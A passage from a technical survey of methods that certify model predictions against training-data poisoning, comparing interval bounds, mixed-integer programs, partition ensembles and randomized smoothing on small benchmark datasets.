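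These starting points must not depend on the data that the perturbation model allows to change. For the film reviews, Sosnin and colleagues assume that GPT-2 was trained on public data distinct from the reviews. For the scans, they aim to protect only the data from the second stage of training.

The certificate proves that, starting from the given pretrained weights, no allowed change to the later training data could alter the prediction. This holds even if the pretraining data was poisoned, but the certificate doesn't rule out that the poisoning caused the prediction. If a person's record appears in both the pretraining data and the later training data, the certificate covers only its deletion from the later data.

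Preprocessing raises the same issue. For handwritten digits, Sosnin and colleagues reduced each image to 32 numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the images vary most. They justify this by assuming that only the labels may be wrong. The argument is valid because PCA doesn't use the labels, so flipping a label doesn't change any inputs.

When PCA is fitted on the training images, removing or replacing one image slightly changes the directions PCA finds, and therefore the 32 numbers for every other image. Subtracting the dataset's average from each feature has the same effect. A certificate that ignores these changes is valid for removal or replacement only if retraining keeps the old preprocessing. One solution is to fit the preprocessing on separate data that the perturbation model leaves unchanged. Preprocessing that handles each point separately,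 such as squaring a feature, is safe for removal.

### The number of changes in a batch

AGT's guarantee holds as long as no batch contains more than n altered points. An attacker who knows the order of the data could put every altered point in the same batch, so this condition is certain to hold only if at most n points in the whole dataset have changed.

The certificate still holds when more than n points have changed, as long as no batch contains more than n of them. Sosnin and colleagues suggest using this when the attacker doesn't know the order and the changed points are spread evenly at random. Bounding the probability that some batch contains more than n changed points then gives a less cautious guarantee, which holds with high probability instead of certainty.

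If points are altered at random, the certificate can hold with high probability for many more than n of them. Suppose training splits 60,000 points into 100 batches of 600 and uses the same batches in every epoch. With n = 10, the certificate is certain to hold for ten altered points. If 200 points are altered at random, each batch contains two of them on average, and the probability that any batch contains more than ten is below 0.1%. Reshuffling between epochs creates new batches, which raises this probability.

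This argument fails if the attacker can choose where the points go, for example when training reads the records in order of arrival. If even one batch exceeds n, the certificate proves nothing about the final prediction, because the error from that batch carries into all later steps.

### Rounding

Lorenz and colleagues built BoundFlow on PyTorch, which doesn't support arithmetic with guaranteed rounding. They say that earlier certification methods have the same limitation, and they expect rounding errors to be negligible. Sosnin and colleagues don't discuss rounding in their program.

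Rounding can make the computed bounds slightly too narrow, and it can make the real training run drift slightly from the one exact arithmetic would give. Graphics processors may also add numbers in a different order each time, so the same data and seed can produce slightly different parameters.

Without a bound on these rounding errors, the certificate is a proof only about an idealized training run with exact arithmetic. For a prediction with a wide margin, it is still strong evidence about the real run. An operator can test how much rounding might matter by widening every interval a little at each step and checking whether the certificate still holds. This test proves the result for the real run only if the added width is at least as large as the worst possible rounding error, both in computing the bounds and in the training run itself.

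## What does optimization add to interval bounds?

Interval AGT is fast because it bounds each quantity separately, but this ignores how the quantities depend on each other. It treats a parameter and its gradient as independent, and its bounds allow different training points to change for different parameters and in different batches. An optimization solver can account for these dependencies. It takes a set of unknowns, constraints on them and one quantity to minimize or maximize, then searches for the most extreme value of that quantity that is possible when all the constraints hold together.

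In the example with four measurements, one of the values 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 may be missing, and θ starts at 1. Each training step replaces θ with 0.8θ + 0.2m, where m is the average of the remaining measurements. Since m always lies in [0.5, 1], solving a step exactly turns an interval [a, b] for θ into [0.8a + 0.1, 0.8b + 0.2]. This gives the exact range after every step. After 20 steps, its width is 0.49, while AGT's interval has width 18.7.

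### Training as a list of constraints

In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues write a whole training run as constraints. Each training point i has a binary variable sᵢ, which is 1 if the point changes and 0 if it doesn't. The budget is then

s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N ≤ n

If features can move by up to ε and labels are 0 or 1, the altered point (x′ᵢ, y′ᵢ) has to satisfy

xᵢ − εsᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + εsᵢ and yᵢ(1 − sᵢ) ≤ y′ᵢ ≤ yᵢ(1 − sᵢ) + sᵢ

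When sᵢ = 0, these constraints leave the point unchanged. When sᵢ = 1, the features can move and the label can take either value. For removal, the parameter update multiplies each point's gradient by 1 − sᵢ and divides the sum by the number of points left. For replacement, the new points are extra unknowns that must come from a bounded domain, such as pixel values between 0 and 1. This requirement bounds the gradients without clipping.

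Every constraint that involves point i uses the same sᵢ, so a point that is missing for one parameter is missing for every parameter in every epoch.

**ReLU.** Suppose a neuron's value before the ReLU, ẑ, lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u. A binary variable a records whether the neuron is active, and the output z satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u·a and z ≤ ẑ − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force z = ẑ, which is possible only if ẑ is at least 0. If a = 0, the first and third force z = 0, which is possible only if ẑ is at most 0. Either way, z = ReLU(ẑ). The fourth constraint has an error in *Abstract Gradient Training*, so only ẑ = 0 satisfies the version given there. The variable a also equals the ReLU's derivative, so the backward pass can reuse it.

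Each ẑ is a sum of weights times incoming values, plus a bias. Because the weights are unknown too, this constraint contains products of two unknowns. The backward pass contains similar products.

**Loss.** The hinge loss is convenient because it consists of straight pieces. For a model with a single output ŷ and a label y′ of 0 or 1, it is

ℓ = ReLU(r), where r = 1 − (2y′ − 1)ŷ

The factor 2y′ − 1 turns the labels 0 and 1 into −1 and 1. The loss is zero once the output has the right sign and is at least 1 in size. Let g be the binary variable in the ReLU constraints for r. When ŷ rises by 1, r changes by −(2y′ − 1), so the derivative of the loss is

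∂ℓ/∂ŷ = −(2y′ − 1)g

If the loss is positive, this derivative is −1 for label 1, so training raises the output, and 1 for label 0, so training lowers it. A later paper by Sosnin and colleagues prints the derivative as −2y′g, which is zero for label 0, so points with that label would have no effect on training. The squared error is simpler to encode because its derivative, 2(ŷ − y′), needs no binary variable. The cross-entropy loss has no exact encoding of this kind.

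**Updates.** The program contains one copy of the parameters for each training step, and a linear constraint links each copy to the one before:

θ⁽ᵗ⁾ = θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ − (α/b) × (sum of the batch's gradients)

The encoding is slightly loose when ẑ or r is exactly zero. Both values of the corresponding binary variable then satisfy the constraints, while real training software always uses the same derivative there. The constraints can therefore allow a few training runs that never happen, but this cannot make a certificate false.

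These programs are large. A network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained for 50 steps on batches of 100, needs about 200,000 binary variables for its ReLUs alone.

The constraints describe training, and the quantity to optimize determines what kind of certificate comes out:

- Minimizing and maximizing each final parameter gives a box Θ that is tighter than AGT's.
- Maximizing chosen combinations of the final parameters gives a polytope Θ, which keeps some of the links between parameters.
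- Minimizing the margin on one test input certifies that prediction directly, without any Θ.

### Relaxing the program

Optimization problems that mix binary variables with products of unknowns are NP-hard in general. A common approach is to relax some constraints, which enlarges the set of allowed values. The minimum can then only fall and the maximum can only rise, so the bounds are looser but still sound.

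McCormick envelopes relax a product by replacing it with four linear inequalities. Let c = vw, with v in [1, 3] and w in [2, 4]. The differences v − 1, 3 − v, w − 2 and 4 − w are never negative, so neither are their products. Multiplying them out gives

- c ≥ 2v + w − 2, from (v − 1)(w − 2) ≥ 0
- c ≥ 4v + 3w − 12, from (3 − v)(4 − w) ≥ 0
- c ≤ 4v + w − 4, from (v − 1)(4 − w) ≥ 0
- c ≤ 2v + 3w − 6, from (3 − v)(w − 2) ≥ 0

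Unlike interval bounds, the inequalities still contain v and w, so the solver can combine them with other constraints. Suppose we also require v + w = 5. Interval arithmetic doesn't use this constraint and gives c in [2, 12]. The envelopes give [4, 7], and the exact range is [4, 6.25].

The envelope's error is at most a quarter of the product of the two interval widths, which is 1 in this example. Envelopes therefore work well only if v and w already have fairly narrow intervals. Sosnin and colleagues get these intervals from interval arithmetic, so very loose intervals also loosen the bounds from the relaxed program.

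The other relaxation lets binary variables take any value from 0 to 1. A budget of one label flip could then be split across ten labels, each one-tenth flipped. For a ReLU, the two upper constraints combine into z ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line that CROWN uses.

Relaxing both the products and the binary variables leaves a linear program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time. But the linear program needs an extra variable for every product in a neuron's weighted sum, for every example in the batch, while the exact program can write the sum as one constraint with products in it.

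One can also split training into windows of a few steps. The solver starts each window from a box of parameters and bounds the parameters at the end of the window, which gives the starting box for the next window. It keeps all the links within a window, but from one window to the next it loses the links between parameters and the record of which points changed. The bounds therefore allow a different point to change in each window.

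### Tighter intervals on a small dataset

Sosnin and colleagues compared these options on their dataset of 128 points forming two interleaving half-moons. The model is a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss. It has 10 parameters, and its features are the cubic combinations of the two coordinates. Training ran for 7 epochs with batches of 64, or 14 steps, and one label could flip. Each window requires 20 optimization problems, a minimum and a maximum for each parameter, and each problem had a time limit of 3,600 seconds.

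IBP took 2.2 seconds, and its ten final intervals had a total width of 339.7. The table gives the total width for the optimization methods, with the time in brackets.

| Steps per window | Linear program | Only binaries relaxed | Only products relaxed | Exact program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311.3 (66 s) | 296.4 (4,418 s) | 207.5 (355 s) | 198.5 (290 s) |
| 3 | 275.4 (60 s) | 244.8 (28,954 s) | 78.2 (37,849 s) | 79.0 (54,192 s) |
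| 5 | 243.7 (86 s) | 233.5 (30,689 s) | 55.8 (58,724 s) | 52.2 (54,634 s) |
| 7 | 228.5 (105 s) | 220.7 (25,170 s) | 65.5 (66,705 s) | 65.1 (67,847 s) |
| 14 (whole run) | 207.7 (157 s) | 201.9 (33,157 s) | 16.6 (9,020 s) | 15.3 (3,240 s) |

The exact program for the whole run shrank the total width by a factor of 22 compared with IBP, but took about 1,500 times as long. The linear program for the whole run took 157 seconds and removed less than 40% of the width.

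Over the whole run, relaxing the products raised the width only from 15.3 to 16.6, while relaxing the binary variables raised it to 201.9. So with a budget of one flip, most of the looseness came from allowing fractional flips spread over many labels.

For the exact program and the one with only products relaxed, the whole run took much less time than windows of three to seven steps. This is probably because the whole run starts from known parameters, so choosing which label flips determines everything else. In a later window, the starting parameters can be anywhere in a box, which the solver also has to search. The time limit also affected some results. With three-step windows, relaxing the products gave a slightly smaller width than the exact program, which can't happen if the solver finishes every problem.

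The exact program's bounds for the whole run matched the ranges that Sosnin and colleagues found by retraining on all 128 altered datasets. For a problem this small, retraining is far quicker than the solver. The solver becomes useful when there are too many altered datasets to retrain on, or infinitely many.

### MIBP-Cert: solving one step at a time

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz et al., NeurIPS 2025) uses windows of a single step. At each step it encodes the forward pass, loss, backward pass and update exactly. It then minimizes and maximizes each new parameter and passes the resulting box to the next step. A network with 102 parameters therefore needs 204 optimization problems per step.

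Including the parameter update in the optimization keeps the link between a parameter and its gradient, so the parameter's interval can narrow during training, which it can't do with interval arithmetic. Lorenz and colleagues show that this avoids the divergence they found in interval training, but they assume convexity, which neural networks don't generally satisfy. They also saw no divergence in their experiments.

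The table compares the certified accuracy of MIBP-Cert, *FullCert* and interval AGT on a half-moons dataset with 100 training points. The network had one hidden layer of 20 neurons, and every feature of every training point could move by up to ε.

| ε | FullCert | AGT | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.9% | 83.8% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 81.4% |

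For small changes to the data, intervals are already tight enough, so the solver adds nothing. At ε = 0.01, MIBP-Cert certifies about ten percentage points more than AGT. At ε = 0.0001, AGT took 0.04 seconds per epoch and MIBP-Cert took 19, and MIBP-Cert was even slower for larger ε.

Lorenz and colleagues also report that MIBP-Cert's results vary much less between random seeds than FullCert's, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 11.2 at ε = 0.01. The two figures may be in different units. The test set has 200 examples, so each prediction counts for half a percentage point, and a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points would require almost identical results for every seed. If 0.06 is a fraction, it equals six percentage points, and the difference is much smaller.

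Compared with FullCert, MIBP-Cert raised certified accuracy on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features from 83% to 94% at ε = 0.001 and from 38% to 51% at ε = 0.01. On two classes of the Iris dataset of flower measurements, the increase was from 88% to 100% at ε = 0.1 and from 20% to 40% at ε = 0.3. With all three classes, the gain was four points, or one flower in a test set of 25.

Constraints can also describe changes that intervals can't. A survey answer with five options usually becomes five numbers, where one is 1 and the rest are 0. If the answer is missing, intervals let each number lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which includes choosing all five options at once. A solver can enforce the constraints that each number is 0 or 1 and that they add up to 1.

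Lorenz and colleagues used this on a health survey of 714 adults over 50, where the model predicts how often someone visits a doctor. They considered three ways in which the training data might be wrong:

| Possible error in the training data | Certified stable | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 56.3% |
| Missing mental health answers could be anything | 98.6% | 56.3% |
| Any missing answer could be anything | 95.8% | 53.5% |
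| People may overstate their mental health by one level | 91.5% | 50.7% |

The model isn't very accurate, but its errors have little to do with the missing answers. More than 95% of the predictions would stay the same whatever valid values the missing answers took.

Computation time grows quickly with the size of the network. One epoch on half-moons at ε = 0.01 took 0.75 seconds with 27 parameters, 4.8 seconds with 102 and 27.7 seconds with 152. The largest network took 37 times as long as the smallest with fewer than six times as many parameters, although Lorenz and colleagues describe the time as roughly in line with the number of parameters. The problem is especially hard to solve when the batches and the changes to the data are both large. In the first two steps, the solver explored 4 search branches with batches of 10 and ε = 0.01, but 174,552 with batches of 100 and ε = 0.1.

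### Polytopes instead of boxes

Even the exact parameter ranges in the 128-point test left some safe inputs without a certificate. The model's output for an input is the sum of its ten parameters, weighted by the input's features. Over the box formed by the parameter ranges, this sum is lowest at a corner, where each parameter is at whichever end of its range makes the sum smallest. Those ten values may come from ten different label flips, although only one flip can happen. The box has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners, but only 129 datasets are possible, counting the original, so most corners don't correspond to any trained model.

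A polytope can cut off such corners. It is a set of the form

Θ = {θ : Aθ ≤ c}

Each row of A is a direction in parameter space, and the matching entry of c is the largest value training can reach in that direction. The solver finds each entry by maximizing the product of that row and the final parameters. A box is the special case in which each direction involves only one parameter.

In the earlier example, the allowed datasets lead only to the parameter vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the true class wins by 1.5 − θ₁ − θ₂. The box contains (1, 1), where the true class loses. The maximum of θ₁ + θ₂ over the reachable vectors is 1, so we can add the constraint θ₁ + θ₂ ≤ 1, which excludes (1, 1). The true class then wins by at least 0.5 everywhere in Θ, so the certificate succeeds.

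The difficulty is choosing which directions to bound. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has a sum and a difference that one might want to bound from both sides. Sosnin and colleagues describe the polytope method, but their experiments use only boxes.

Zhu and colleagues track how parameters depend on each other without calling a solver for every direction. They use a zonotope, in which each parameter is a fixed number plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. For example, θ₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e and θ₂ = 0.5 − 0.5e describe the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), where θ₁ + θ₂ is always 1. Gradient descent multiplies these unknowns together and keeps adding new ones, so after each step the method replaces the products with linear terms and merges some unknowns to limit their number. Both operations can only enlarge the set, so it still contains every reachable parameter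 vector.

For a linear classifier, the best direction for certifying one test input is that input's own feature vector, because bounding it gives the exact worst output. But the solver is then bounding a single prediction, and the rest of Θ is unnecessary.

### One problem for one prediction

The most direct approach puts the test input into the same program as the training run. After the last update, the program adds a forward pass for the test input, and the solver minimizes the margin over all allowed datasets:

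minimize sₜ(θ⁽ᵀ⁾) − sₖ(θ⁽ᵀ⁾) over every D′ in T(D)

Here sₜ and sₖ are the logits of the predicted class and a rival class, and θ⁽ᵀ⁾ denotes the final parameters. If the minimum is positive for every rival, no allowed dataset changes the prediction. If it is negative for some rival, the solver returns an altered dataset that changes the prediction. The method is therefore sound and complete, apart from exact ties. Because it certifies over only the reachable parameters, it can cover predictions that fail the stability check over any larger Θ.

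*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin and colleagues, February 2026) presents the first exact certification method for ordinary gradient training. Sabanayagam and colleagues had already found exact certificates for label flips, but they used a kernel approximation of very wide networks.

The experiments in the 2026 paper count errors over a whole test set instead of minimizing one margin. A binary variable pⱼ holds the predicted label of test input j, and the solver maximizes

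(sum of 1 − pⱼ over inputs with label 1) + (sum of pⱼ over inputs with label 0)

The printed formula swaps its two cases. The method gives a point-wise certificate for a single test input and a collective certificate for many, so the certified accuracy over many inputs can be higher than a point-wise count on the same data.

All the models had one linear layer, and the solver had an hour for each problem:

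| Dataset | Training points | Test points | Features | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, two classes | 80 | 20 | 4 | Classification |
| Half-moons | 100 | 40 | 9 | Classification |
| Diabetes | 320 | 89 | 10 | Predicting disease progression |

On the half-moons dataset, the solver found the worst possible set of label flips and proved it was the worst for budgets of up to five flips. This is only slightly better than exhaustive search, which Sosnin and colleagues could finish for budgets of up to about four. Raising the budget from four flips to five increases the number of possible altered datasets from about 4 million to 79 million.

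The solver has a clearer advantage when exhaustive search is impossible. On Iris, an attacker could replace eight of the 80 training points with arbitrary ones, so there were infinitely many altered datasets. On the diabetes data, an attacker tried to keep training from converging by shifting 50 labels by up to 0.5. The best attack made the training loss oscillate instead of falling steadily.

The existing incomplete methods gave a certified accuracy of 0% in all of these settings. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets, in which each altered point has a large effect. Exact certification therefore works best on the kind of problem where interval AGT works worst, so there are hardly any problems on which both methods have useful results to compare.

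Three additions made the exact program faster:

- **A search for attacks.** A separate program swaps a few altered points for unaltered ones, retrains many models at once on a graphics processor, and passes any stronger attack to the solver.
- **Tighter limits on the test outputs.** The ReLU-style constraints need a lower and an upper limit for every test output. Finding them one by one takes two hard problems per test input. Sosnin and colleagues instead bound the output for one made-up input that can lie anywhere among the test points, which takes two problems in total.
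- **Separate variables for new points.** If any training point might be replaced, every point's gradient needs loose limits. The faster program keeps tight limits for the original points and adds n new points with loose ones. Binary variables then decide which original gradients the new ones replace.

On Iris, the tighter limits helped the solver prove its bounds sooner but hardly helped it find attacks. The search for attacks helped with that, and using both greatly reduced the time needed to prove that an attack was the worst possible.

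A point-wise version would have to solve a new program for every test input, and each program would contain the whole training run. If each took an hour, 10,000 inputs would take more than a year on one machine. With a parameter set Θ, the slow step happens only once.

### Stopping the solver early

A solver that runs out of time can still give a valid certificate. Most solvers for these programs use branch and bound. They solve a relaxed version of the problem, then split the problem into two branches, for example one where a certain label flips and one where it doesn't, and solve the relaxed version of each. They discard branches that can't contain the optimum and keep splitting the others.

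When minimizing a margin, the solver tracks the smallest margin it has found for an actual altered dataset and the smallest relaxed minimum among the branches still open. The relaxed minimum of a branch is never above any true margin in that branch, so no allowed dataset can push the margin below the smaller of these two numbers, which is called the dual bound.

Suppose the solver stops after an hour with a dual bound of 0.1 and a best dataset that gives a margin of 0.4. The true minimum is between 0.1 and 0.4, so the prediction is certified stable. If the dual bound is −0.2 instead, the result is undecided. If the solver has found a dataset with a margin of −0.05, the prediction is not stable. Certification depends only on the sign of the minimum, so the solver can stop as soon as the dual bound is positive or it finds a dataset with a negative margin.

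The same applies when a solver computes the ends of a parameter interval. Each end has to be the dual bound, because the solver may not have found the most extreme possible value.

On the half-moons dataset, the solver reached its time limit for budgets of six or more, but its dual bound still gave an upper limit on the number of test errors. Sosnin and colleagues note that these bounds are never weaker than those of the incomplete methods, because the program starts with limits from the same interval calculations.

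Solvers also work with limited precision. All of these experiments use Gurobi, which by default accepts a value of 0.00001 for a binary variable that should be zero. If a ReLU's upper limit u is 1,000, the constraint z ≤ u·a then lets a neuron that should be off output 0.01. Tight limits reduce both this error and the solving time, but a margin very close to zero still needs a separate check.

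## How many predictions are certified in practice, and how do other methods compare?

Exact solvers can handle only a few hundred training points, so results on larger datasets come from interval bounds. With these bounds, the fraction of certified predictions depends as much on the training procedure as on the budget.

### Half-moons maps

Sosnin and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on 3,000 half-moons points, with the same cubic features as in their 128-point test. They trained for 10 epochs with all the points in one batch, which took only ten steps. They then mapped the inputs for which interval AGT could not certify the prediction as stable, for several budgets and four kinds of change to the data.

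The uncertified inputs lie around the model's decision boundary, and predictions far from it withstand larger budgets. The uncertified region was largest for replacement and smallest for removal. Removal gave the smallest region because its bounds use only the gradients of points in the dataset, whereas for changes to features or labels, AGT has to allow for the worst altered version of each point. The maps show which inputs are safe, but they don't give certified accuracy, which would depend on how many test inputs fall in the uncertified region and how many of the others the model gets right.

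### Retinal scans

The retinal-scan experiment is closer to a real application. The model is a small convolutional network, and AGT covers only the fine-tuning of its last layer. Fine-tuning added a class for drusen, the rarest abnormality, and ran for two epochs. Each batch had 6,000 scans, 3,000 of them showing drusen. Only the drusen scans could be poisoned, and the poisoning budget applied to each batch.

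They plot certified accuracy as a curve that falls as the budget grows, next to the nominal accuracy of the fine-tuned model. The most useful comparison is with the accuracy of the pretrained model. Once certified accuracy drops below that level, the certificate can't rule out that fine-tuning on the suspect scans made the model worse. This happened at the following budgets:

- **Labels only:** about 600 mislabelled scans per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans.
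- **Features only:** about 500 scans per batch, with each pixel changing by up to 0.02.

If an attacker could change both features and labels, certified accuracy fell faster.

Sosnin and colleagues (2024) also attacked this model by labelling randomly chosen drusen scans as healthy. Its accuracy dropped significantly but stayed within the certified bounds. A random attack is weaker than the worst case, so the gap between the measured accuracy and the bounds doesn't show how loose the bounds are.

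### Regression

Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons on the household electricity data, for one epoch in batches of 10,000. Their upper limit on its mean squared error was still informative when all 10,000 points in every batch could change slightly.

They also fine-tuned the fully connected layers of a network that predicts steering angles from video, using a new video with difficult lighting. They trained for two epochs with batches of 10,000 frames and assumed that some of the new steering labels might be slightly wrong. Fine-tuning reduced the nominal error on the new video. The certified error rose with the number of suspect labels, at a rate that depended strongly on how far each label could move.

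### FullCert's two datasets

In the main experiments with *FullCert*, every feature of the training points and of the test input could move by up to ε. Lorenz and colleagues trained three-layer networks in batches of 100 for up to 100 epochs:

| Dataset | Training points | ε | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 1,000 | 0.001 | 75% |
| Handwritten ones and sevens | about 10,000 | 0.0001 | 60% |

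A classifier that always gives the same answer would have a certified accuracy of about 50% on either dataset, and the second result is only slightly better than that. Lorenz and colleagues don't report the nominal accuracy of these models, so we can't tell how many uncertified predictions were wrong and how many were right but too hard to certify.

Pretraining on 100 clean examples raised certified accuracy because less of the training used data that might have changed. The benefit of the certified training stage shrank as the pretrained model improved. Near the optimum, the final certified accuracy was about the same as accuracy after pretraining.

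For two-layer networks on the half-moons dataset, average certified accuracy was 36.7% at ε = 0.1, which is worse than a constant classifier. The standard deviation across random seeds was 14.8 percentage points.

### Which training runs certify best

Sosnin and colleagues got their results with unusually large batches and short training:

| Data | Trained part | Batch size | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
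| Half-moons | Logistic regression | 3,000 (all) | 10 |
| Handwritten digits | Linear model, 32 features | 60,000 (all) | 3 |
| Household electricity | One hidden layer of 50 neurons | 10,000 | 1 |
| Retinal scans | Last layer only | 6,000 | 2 |
| Driving video | Fully connected layers | 10,000 | 2 |

**Large batches** help keep the bounds tight. Under replacement, doubling the batch size halves the width that one step can add to a parameter's interval when the gradients are known exactly. It also halves the number of steps per epoch. Compared with a single batch of all 3,000 half-moons points, batches of 100 would let each step add 30 times as much width and would take 30 times as many steps per epoch. One epoch could then add 900 times as much width, even before the gradient bounds start to loosen. Larger batches also gave tighter bounds on the electricity data.

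Training for few epochs helps because the intervals grow with every step. A higher learning rate can reduce the number of steps needed, but on the electricity data it also made the bounds loosen faster.

**Small models** have fewer uncertain quantities to multiply together. The bounds for the electricity data became looser when the network was wider or deeper. On half-moons, FullCert's certified accuracy at ε = 0.01 rose from 71.5% with 10 neurons per layer to 72.5% with 20 and 79.0% with 30, then fell to 63.0% with 40. A network that is too small may fit the data poorly, which also limits how many predictions can be certified correct.

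**Two-class tasks** avoid the loose softmax bounds. The reduction to 32 features for the ten handwritten digits was meant to compensate for those bounds.

Dataset size also matters. Incomplete methods certified nothing on the datasets of 80 to 320 points that Sosnin and colleagues used to test their exact solver.

These choices can reduce nominal accuracy, which certified accuracy can never exceed. For example, a model trained for three steps may not fit the data as well as one trained for thousands. The best setting for certification therefore balances fitting the data against keeping Θ small.

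### Partition ensembles

Some methods certify a prediction without bounding any parameters. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, splits the training data into k separate parts and trains one model on each. The ensemble predicts the class that gets the most votes. Each training point belongs to only one part, so changing its label affects only one model and at most one vote.

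Suppose 12 models vote on an input, and ties go to the class with the lower number:

| Class | Votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 |

The ensemble predicts class 2. With one label flip, an attacker can at most move one vote from class 2 to a rival, which narrows the gap between them by two. After two flips in favour of class 1, class 2 still wins by 6 votes to 4. After three, the vote is 5 to 5 and class 1 wins the tie. Against class 3, class 2 would still win after three flips because it wins that tie. The prediction is therefore certified stable for two flips.

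In general, let the winning class c have v_c votes, and let a rival k have v_k votes. Let t_k be 1 if ties between them go to k, and 0 if they go to c. After r label flips, c has at least v_c − r votes and k has at most v_k + r. The winner is safe from k if

v_c − r ≥ v_k + r + t_k

Solving for r and taking the strongest rival gives the certified budget that Mohgaonkar and colleagues state for DPA:

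⌊(v_c − max over k ≠ c of (v_k + t_k)) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The rule needs only the votes, so the models can be of any kind.

The data split must not let one change affect several parts. For label flips, the program can sort the training inputs without using their labels and then split the sorted list. The models can also share features learned from all the inputs, as long as that learning doesn't use any labels.

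If the attacker can add or remove points, each point should be assigned to a part based only on the point itself, for example with a hash function. Replacing a point can then affect two models, the one that loses the old point and the one that gains the new one, so each replacement counts as two changes in the formula.

Even if all k models agree, the certified budget is at most k/2 changes, so certifying hundreds of changes takes at least twice as many models. But using more models leaves less data for each. With 3,000 models and 60,000 handwritten digits, each model trains on only 20 images.

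### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds noise to the training data so that a few real changes make little difference. Rosenfeld and colleagues applied it to label flips. With two classes, suppose we flip each training label at random with probability q < 1/2, train a model on the result, and record its prediction for x. The smoothed classifier returns the label that would come up most often if we repeated this many times.

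A simple version of the certificate follows from comparing probabilities. The random flips leave each label unchanged with probability 1 − q and change it with probability q. If an attacker changes one original label, the probability of any particular noisy dataset therefore rises by a factor of at most (1 − q)/q. If the attacker changes r labels, it rises by a factor of at most ((1 − q)/q)ʳ.

Let p be the probability that a model trained on noisy labels predicts the winning label. The losing label has probability 1 − p, and it can't win if

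(1 − p) × ((1 − q)/q)ʳ < ½

For example, let p = 0.99 and q = 0.3. Each flipped label can multiply the losing label's probability by at most 7/3. Four flips can raise that probability from 0.01 to at most 0.30, but five could raise it to 0.69, so the prediction is certified stable for four flips. With the same p and q = 0.4, it is certified for nine. More noise reduces the effect of each flip, but it also makes the models less accurate, so p usually falls.

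Rosenfeld and colleagues use a tighter comparison than this one. They also use a linear classifier, which lets them calculate a bound on p directly instead of training many models.

For neural networks, smoothing usually means training many models on random versions of the data to estimate p, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty. Lorenz and colleagues describe an early example that used 100 black-and-white images of two digits and could guarantee a prediction against changes to two pixels across all the training images and the test image.

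Lorenz and colleagues also compared FullCert with BagFlip, which trains 1,000 models for one task and gives guarantees that hold with high probability. BagFlip covers arbitrary changes to a small share of the features or labels, while FullCert covers tiny changes to all the features. Each method certified predictions well for its own kind of change but not for the other. They conclude that a direct comparison is impossible.

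### The comparison on handwritten digits

AGT, DPA and randomized smoothing all cover label flips. Sosnin and colleagues compared the three methods on MNIST, the standard dataset of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, by plotting certified accuracy against the number of flipped labels. They took the curves for DPA and smoothing from the original papers.

DPA had higher certified accuracy than AGT at every budget. AGT did better than smoothing when there were few flips, but not when there were many.

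The DPA results required training 3,000 models, which took about 20 hours at 0.4 minutes per model. DPA also has to store all of these models and run each one on every new input. AGT trained one linear model for three steps and computed its bounds in a few seconds.

Each DPA model was larger than the AGT model and its training was less restricted, so part of the gap may come from DPA's models being more accurate before any labels change. The comparison doesn't measure how much.

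The methods also differ in which model they certify. AGT certifies the model that a given training run produces, whereas DPA and smoothing construct a new predictor that is easy to certify. A bank that already uses a single neural network for loan decisions can't use DPA to certify that network's decisions. It would have to replace the network with an ensemble, which might decide some cases differently even if the training data is clean.

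This advantage is smaller in practice because a team may have to change its training procedure for AGT too. Certifying against replacement requires gradient clipping, and useful bounds usually require large batches and few epochs. If the team can choose any predictor and has the resources to train thousands of models, the MNIST results suggest that DPA is the better choice for label flips. AGT makes more sense when the team has to keep a single model or lacks the resources for an ensemble.

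### Exact certificates for very wide networks

DPA treats each model as a black box and assumes that one flipped label can always change its vote. If the models are more robust than that, the certificate understates how many flipped labels the prediction can withstand. A tighter certificate requires knowing how many flips each model can withstand.

Sabanayagam and colleagues found a way to calculate this exactly for very wide neural networks. As the layers of a network get wider, training it becomes equivalent to training a simpler kind of model called a kernel method. A kernel Q(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. In this case it is the neural tangent kernel, which compares the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters at the two inputs:

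Q(x, x′) = E[∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)]

where E is the average over random initial parameters. This kernel doesn't depend on the training labels, so label flips leave it unchanged.

For two classes with labels +1 and −1, the equivalent model is a support vector machine. It predicts the sign of

Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ Q(x, xᵢ)

where i runs over the training points. Training chooses the weights αᵢ, each between 0 and a constant C. A label flip changes yᵢ, but it can also change all the weights. Sabanayagam and colleagues handle this by adding the conditions for optimal weights to a mixed-integer program, which then finds the worst set of flips. This is NP-hard, and it works for only a few hundred labelled points.

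In April 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues published a much faster method. They choose C small enough that

C × Σⱼ |Q(xᵢ, xⱼ)| ≤ 1 for every training point i

Every weight then equals C, whatever the labels are. To see why, note that training minimizes

−Σᵢ αᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ Q(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The derivative with respect to αᵢ is at most −1 + C × Σⱼ |Q(xᵢ, xⱼ)|, which is never positive. Raising a weight therefore never worsens the objective, so setting every weight to its maximum is optimal.

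The prediction is now the sign of Σᵢ yᵢ Q(x, xᵢ), a vote in which each training point is weighted by its similarity to x. Flipping a label reverses the sign of that point's contribution and leaves the others unchanged, so the best attack flips the labels with the largest contributions first.

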